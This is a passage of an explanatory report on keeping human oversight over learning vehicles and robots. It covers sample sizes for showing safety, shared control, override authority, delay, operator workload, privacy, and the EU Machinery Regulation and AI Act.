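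Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents at all of Uber's test sites while the software was driving, and none involved a car hitting a pedestrian. If each lap counts as an independent trial, the upper limit on the rate of hitting a pedestrian was 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000 laps. But most laps did not include the situation that led to the crash. If someone crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk on one lap in 100, there were only 500 relevant encounters, and the upper limit would be 0.6% per encounter, or about one in 167.

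Showing that deaths are rare takes far more driving. To show that a car kills fewer than one person per 100 million kilometres, a company would need to drive 300 million kilometres without a death, or nearly 17 million laps of the Tempe route.

Comparing two safety systems also takes large samples. In the invented yard, halving the operator's inattention left 5.4 joint misses per 1,000 encounters, and halving the machine's misses as well left 2.7. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 9,000 encounters with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Sun and colleagues, whose driving study was large for this field, recorded 1,312 takeovers. Staged encounters with dummies would help, because they are safe to repeat and researchers can include as many encounters in the dark as they need.

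Encounters are also rarely independent. Three thousand encounters with the same ten loaders are weak evidence of how the vehicle would treat a visiting child. If only 300 of those encounters were in the dark, the limit for darkness would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

A learning machine makes the problem worse, because each new policy may behave differently and strictly needs its own record. If the yard vehicle has 1,000 encounters a week and the company updates its policy every Monday, the company can't show that any version's rate of harm is below about 3 in 1,000.

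## Which design decisions remain, and how do they conflict?

If the company updated the yard vehicle's policy every quarter instead of every week, each version would have about 13,000 encounters with bystanders. If all of them ended without harm, the company could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm was below about 1 in 4,300. But by the end of the quarter, the policy would not account for any changes in the yard over the previous three months.

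### Should the policy keep learning in use?

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives developers three options once a machine is in use: let the policy keep learning, freeze it, or retrain it when the environment changes.

The case for letting the policy keep learning is that yards change. A new fence may hide the footpath, or lorries may start to arrive through a different gate. A frozen policy handles such changes only as well as its earlier training allows. If freezing was the wrong choice, the operator will probably have to intervene more often as the months pass.

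The case for freezing a policy is that it makes testing easier. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) explain in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that traditional safety assessment assumes that assessors have the machine in its final form and can predict all the conditions it will meet. A policy that keeps learning has no final form. They suggest doing part of the assessment while the machine is working, with a monitor that checks its behaviour against safety requirements and prevents violations. This is easier than assessing the machine in advance, because the monitor needs to check only what the machine is doing now, not everything it might do.

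A safety filter is a monitor of this kind, but it checks only the requirements that somebody has written down. If the vehicle no longer gives way at the footpath but keeps the minimum distance, the filter will not react, even though a driver who expects the vehicle to give way may walk in front of it. Signs that learning in use was a mistake include near misses soon after updates and a vehicle that takes the same corner differently from one week to the next.

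As a compromise, engineers can retrain the system elsewhere, then run the new version on the vehicle without giving it control and compare its commands with those of the old version. This puts no bystander at risk, but it can't show how the operator will behave with the new version, because she is still reacting to the old one.

### Operators adapt too

Systems that infer the operator's goal from her commands usually assume that she gives the same commands with or without assistance. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested that assumption in two studies.

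In the first, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. The ball could cross the window in less than a second, so it was hard to control by hand. Software estimated which bubble the player wanted and steered towards the likely targets. Each person played for one minute with no assistance, one minute with an equal blend of the player's and the software's commands, and one minute with the software doing all the steering, when the keys affected only its estimate of the target. The order varied between players.

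Players popped more bubbles with more assistance, and they also described different strategies. The table shows how many of the 24 mentioned each one.

| Strategy | No assistance | Equal blend | Software steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific plan of their own | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
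| Pressing as little as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The players' key presses matched these descriptions, since players changed direction significantly less as the assistance increased. One player with the equal blend said they "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me".

A policy trained on an operator's past behaviour can misread her current behaviour if assistance has changed how she steers. Suppose that, without assistance, an operator heading for bay 7 moves the lever left at a certain point 90% of the time, and an operator heading for bay 3 does so 20% of the time. If both bays are equally likely beforehand, one movement to the left raises the probability of bay 7 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. With assistance, she steers less carefully, and the two figures become 50% and 40%. The correct probability is now only 56%, but software that uses the old figures still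 calculates 82%. After three independent movements to the left, it calculates 99% when the correct figure is 66%, so it would treat bay 7 as practically certain but be wrong about a third of the time.

The second study used a real robot arm on a public walkway. Thirty people tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets with a joystick, while the software pulled the arm towards false goals around the cups. When the joystick and the software had equal weight, people succeeded in 42 of 120 trials. Aronson and Short then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. The 16 weakest participants got a slower arm and 80% of the weight, and succeeded in 61 of 64 trials. Nine kept the original settings and succeeded in 16 of 36. The five strongest got a faster arm and only 20% of the weight, and still succeeded in 10 of 20.

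Players could have achieved some of this success without changing strategy. A person who sees the arm drift right will push left without having learned anything about the software. Players improved slightly within each set of four trials, by 0.3 successes on average over the whole session, but practice with any unfamiliar joystick might have the same effect. Nobody tried the task without the misleading assistance, so there is no baseline. The results of the five strongest players are more interesting, because their commands had a quarter of the weight of the software's and they could hardly have succeeded by pushing harder. They may have learned to change which false goal the software inferred, or to find positions where the arm stayed still. Several people described looking for such positions.

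Aronson and Short caution that both tasks were simple, so operators may not adapt as well to complicated assistance. They suggest making the software's estimate of the goal easy to understand, so people can learn to work with it.

When the policy learns as well, the operator and the policy each adapt to changes in the other. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, cite evidence that people's feedback depends on the robot's current policy, so it may be wrong to treat the two as independent. In the yard, interventions might jump after each update and then fall over the next fortnight. The company could easily conclude that the policy had improved when the operator had only got used to it. Fewer updates, announced in advance, would make these explanations easier to tell apart.

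### Showing who is in control

The operator can adapt only to what she can see. If she pushes the lever left and the vehicle goes straight on, the software may have changed her command, the connection may be slow, or the lever may be broken. Each calls for a different response, but without an explanation she will probably just push harder.

For machines at work, Retzlaff and colleagues recommend explanations that are quick, simple and easy to ignore. An explanation that arrives several seconds late describes a situation that has already passed. They suggest that the machine show its planned actions, and that experienced users be able to turn explanations off or request them. They also propose borrowing two ideas from car dashboards, a warning light for when the software is uncertain and a start-up check that the system is working and has interpreted its surroundings correctly.

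In the yard, the display could draw the vehicle's planned path, mark the person or object that caused a change of command, and use a coloured border to show whose command the vehicle is following. A written reason would take longer to read than the vehicle takes to stop, so it would be better in a report after the trip.

The warning light is worth having, but a policy can be wrong without being uncertain. An operator who treats an unlit warning light as proof of safety would be worse off than one with no light. Gu and colleagues suggest that a robot could show uncertainty by hesitating visibly, though they think how to communicate a robot's internal state needs further research.

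Handovers need a clear rule as well. If the software returns control while the operator is looking at another vehicle, nobody is driving. The software could instead keep control and slow the vehicle until she confirms that she has taken over.

Bystanders have no display, so any signal has to come from the vehicle itself, which could, for example, project its planned path onto the ground. A visitor will first see this signal while crossing the yard, so the company should test it on people who have had no explanation. The signs of a poor operator display are takeovers when nothing was wrong, or an operator who cannot say after an incident whether she or the software was steering.

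### Who prevails when they disagree?

The operator may know that the shape by the gate is only a tarpaulin, while the machine may have detected a cleaner she missed. It therefore makes sense to give the operator the final say on where to go and the machine the final say on how close it may drive to people.

When the two speed commands differ, the vehicle could follow the lower one. Either the operator or the software could then stop it, but both would have to agree to speed it up. This rule would protect the cleaner even if only one of them detected her. It fails where stopping is itself dangerous, as on a motorway or in front of a fire exit, and frequent false alarms from the software would make the vehicle slow down or stop unnecessarily.

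Suppose the software stops the vehicle ten times a day because it detects a person the operator cannot see on her cameras, and only one of the ten detections is correct. If she may override the stop and always does, she sends the vehicle towards a real person once a day. If overrides are forbidden and each stop ends by itself after 20 seconds, the company loses just over three minutes a day. But if someone has to walk out and check before each stop ends, and this takes five minutes, the company loses 50 minutes a day and staff would be tempted to cover the sensor.

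A better override would lower the speed and leave the separation rule switched on. With the yard's earlier figures, the vehicle needs a gap of 1.5 metres at 0.5 m/s, compared with 4.4 metres at 2 m/s. It could creep past the tarpaulin and still stop for the cleaner if its sensors detected her.

The company can use its records to check whether it has given the operator the right amount of authority. Near misses after overrides suggest that she has too much, while idle vehicles and covered sensors suggest that she has too little.

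### Are people too slow?

Manheim (2018) argues in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* that people cannot be the main safeguard for fast software, which companies use largely because it reacts faster than people do. Requiring a person to approve every decision removes that advantage, but if no one is involved, the mistakes that software makes when its surroundings change go uncorrected. He proposes that people set the limits within which the software acts, instead of judging each action.

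The strongest limits are ones that designers can prove safe. Manheim's example is a rule that a car must stay far enough behind the next one to stop even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car follows a full set of such rules, none will collide. The proof requires a complete model of how the cars move. Circuit breakers, such as the limits on price changes in financial markets, are at the other extreme. They need no model but guarantee much less.

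Manheim proposes an in-between option, a "dynamic safety envelope" of limits that people adjust at their own pace, with help from software that detects unusual changes. In the yard, a supervisor could lower the speed limit near the fence on the morning of a school visit, and the vehicle would handle each braking decision within that limit. But somebody has to change the limit in time. If the children arrive at 10:00 and the supervisor lowers the limit at 10:05, the vehicle passes them at its normal speed for five minutes. Manheim's own example is software that bans accounts for spreading online propaganda, and he knew of no existing system that worked as he proposed.

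*Variable autonomy* is another way to address the problem Manheim raises. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) describe systems whose autonomy can move between full human and full machine control, for all or part of a task. They agree that involving a person in every decision creates bottlenecks, and that some tasks, such as preventing a collision, happen too fast for people. But they argue that leaving people out altogether weakens their skills and their awareness of the situation, so a person should be able to take control when conditions call for it.

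Methnani and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may not respond to a request to take over, and that assuming an immediate takeover can lead to failure. They suggest that the system should sometimes start the transfer of control itself, for example when the operator is unresponsive or under extreme stress. Their detailed example is about a credit card company, and they did not test the idea on a machine.

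The two proposals work well together. Fixed limits protect the cleaner during the seconds it takes to transfer control, and variable autonomy lets somebody deal with a fallen pallet that the limits do not cover.

### Communication delay

Remote control slows the operator's response further. If the connection between the yard and the office adds 0.4 seconds, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.8 metres before it responds. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.64 metres in that time, so the vehicle needs about 1.4 metres more space.

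Emergency braking should run on the vehicle itself because it can't tolerate a delay, though commands about the route usually can. Designers also have to decide what the vehicle does if the connection fails. Stopping is reasonable in a yard but not on a level crossing.

Delay also affects learning. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people's feedback always comes after the action it concerns and may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence of actions. If the software ignores the delay, it may penalize the correction instead of the mistake. Time stamps can correct for the connection delay, but not for the operator's reaction time, which varies.

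### Workload and loss of skill

Suppose a supervisor looks after four vehicles, and each needs her help three times an hour, for four minutes each time. She is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, so a vehicle will often have to wait while she helps another. If a better policy reduces the calls to one per vehicle per hour, she is busy for 16 minutes. The company may then give her twelve vehicles, which brings her back to 48 minutes.

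The operator now takes control of each vehicle a third as often, but she is as busy as before. Her job has become harder because the remaining interventions are probably the difficult ones. The better policy has reduced staffing instead of improving safety.

If she keeps four vehicles, she gets less practice in total. Retzlaff and colleagues cite research showing that guidance can help people at first but harm their performance and learning in the long run. The company could have her drive by hand for half an hour each week, in a simulator or while the yard is empty. This takes time, and the better the policy becomes, the harder it will be to persuade a manager that the practice is worthwhile. Timed practice takeovers would show whether her skill was declining before she needed it in an emergency.

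More explanations do not solve the workload problem either. Each one helps the operator understand a single vehicle, but with twelve vehicles on the screen she has to divide her attention among all the explanations. The company may have to choose between giving her fewer vehicles with full explanations and giving her more vehicles but showing her only what needs a decision.

### Who is recorded?

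Operator monitoring and person detection both record people. The operator knows about the camera in her office, but a lorry driver may not know that the vehicle is recording him, and he can't avoid it if the only way to the washroom crosses the yard.

The simplest way to protect bystanders' privacy is for the vehicle to process its images on board and delete them immediately, but investigators would then have no images to examine after an accident. In Tempe, footage from the camera facing the operator was essential to explaining the crash. A compromise is to keep one minute of video around each intervention. With six interventions in an eight-hour shift, the vehicle would keep six minutes, or 1.25% of the shift's video. But it would delete the most important footage if it passed a hand's breadth from a cleaner and nobody noticed.

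People are harder to identify from lidar on the outside of the vehicle than from video, but lidar is less useful for seeing which way someone is looking. Inside the office, the purpose of the data matters at least as much as its type. If managers use drowsiness alerts to discipline the operator, she has a good reason to cover the camera. Recordings that nobody reviews, like most of Uber's before the crash, intrude on privacy without preventing anything.

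In the EU, these recordings fall under both data protection law and safety law. Under the current text of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's general data protection rules remain in force, apart from narrow exceptions, so a manufacturer cannot treat a safety purpose as general permission to record.

### Two sets of requirements

Retzlaff and colleagues divide a project into phases and describe what people do in each and what explanations they need. Their running example is a forestry robot that must deal with both its operator and bystanders.

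| Phase | What people do | What explanations should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Define the task, the actions and the reward | A comparison with other versions, in brief or in depth |
| Learning | Give feedback, advice and demonstrations | Quick answers that an expert in the job can understand |
| Evaluation | Test the limits and decide whether the machine is ready | A readable summary of what it has learned, even for a large policy |
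| Deployment | Work with the machine and decide where to use it | Fast, clear information that does not distract |

The survey describes deployment as the most demanding phase and reports few methods that suit it. For evaluation, it recommends making mistakes on purpose, such as sending the robot to a place it cannot reach. In the yard, testers could also give the vehicle contradictory commands or let go of the lever halfway round a corner. These requirements mainly concern whether people understand the machine. The survey does not show how many injuries better explanations would prevent.

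In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) offer SAFE-RL, a framework of 17 questions that is closer to a checklist, although they stress that developers must support each answer with evidence rather than just tick boxes. Six questions cover readiness for the real world, such as whether training included enough different scenarios. Six cover risk management, including automatic overrides. The other five cover whether people can take control, whether they get the information they need to oversee the system, and whether investigators could analyse a failure afterwards.

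Three experts tried the framework on their own projects, two with drones and one with small ground vehicles. All three had helped to revise it, so this was not an independent test. One expert described a specific statistical method when asked how the system would detect unfamiliar situations, while another admitted to having no complete answer. The expert with the ground vehicles, when asked what the system would highlight for a human overseer, replied that there would be no overseer after training. The questions are useful because they expose such gaps, but the framework has no criteria for which gaps should stop a project. None of its ten subgoals mentions bystanders, so the yard company would have to add its own questions about them.

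### Laws and standards

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace the current Machinery Directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It would cover the yard vehicle and industrial arms, while cars and surgical robots come mainly under other laws. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) says the regulation aims to protect the health and safety of persons in general. That includes a visitor in the yard as well as the operator.

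The regulation introduces a supervisor role for self-driving mobile machines. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it, as the farm machinery association CEMA explains in *The new machinery regulation is published*. For machines that change through learning, the regulation's Annex III requires manufacturers to fix the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change the settings in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The yard vehicle could learn faster routes, but it would have to keep its separation distance at or above the safe limit.

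The regulation describes such machines as having "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the term technically, as Cristal Standards' *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025) points out. A manufacturer that freezes a vehicle's learned policy before sale may therefore be unsure whether the rules for learning machines apply.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks to bystanders. The act's definition of an AI system also covers systems that adapt after deployment.

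However, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Since an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, only a few other articles of the act apply to AI in these products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation could therefore be in force for up to 18 months before its new oversight rules apply. During that time, its general safety requirements will apply, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

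For industrial robots, the main international standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The revision incorporated much of TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. Eder and colleagues described TS 15066 while it was still a draft. Under that draft, experts assessed the risks of each task and set a maximum speed and a minimum distance from people. The protective measures focused on the robot's operators, and the hardware, software, workplace and task were expected to be final before work began.

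Eder and colleagues warned that this conflicts with teaching a robot new tasks on the job. Even if a person demonstrates a movement safely, the robot may carry it out differently, so the original risk assessment may no longer hold. By the same reasoning, a company that updates a robot's policy weekly would have to consider with each update whether its assessment was still valid.
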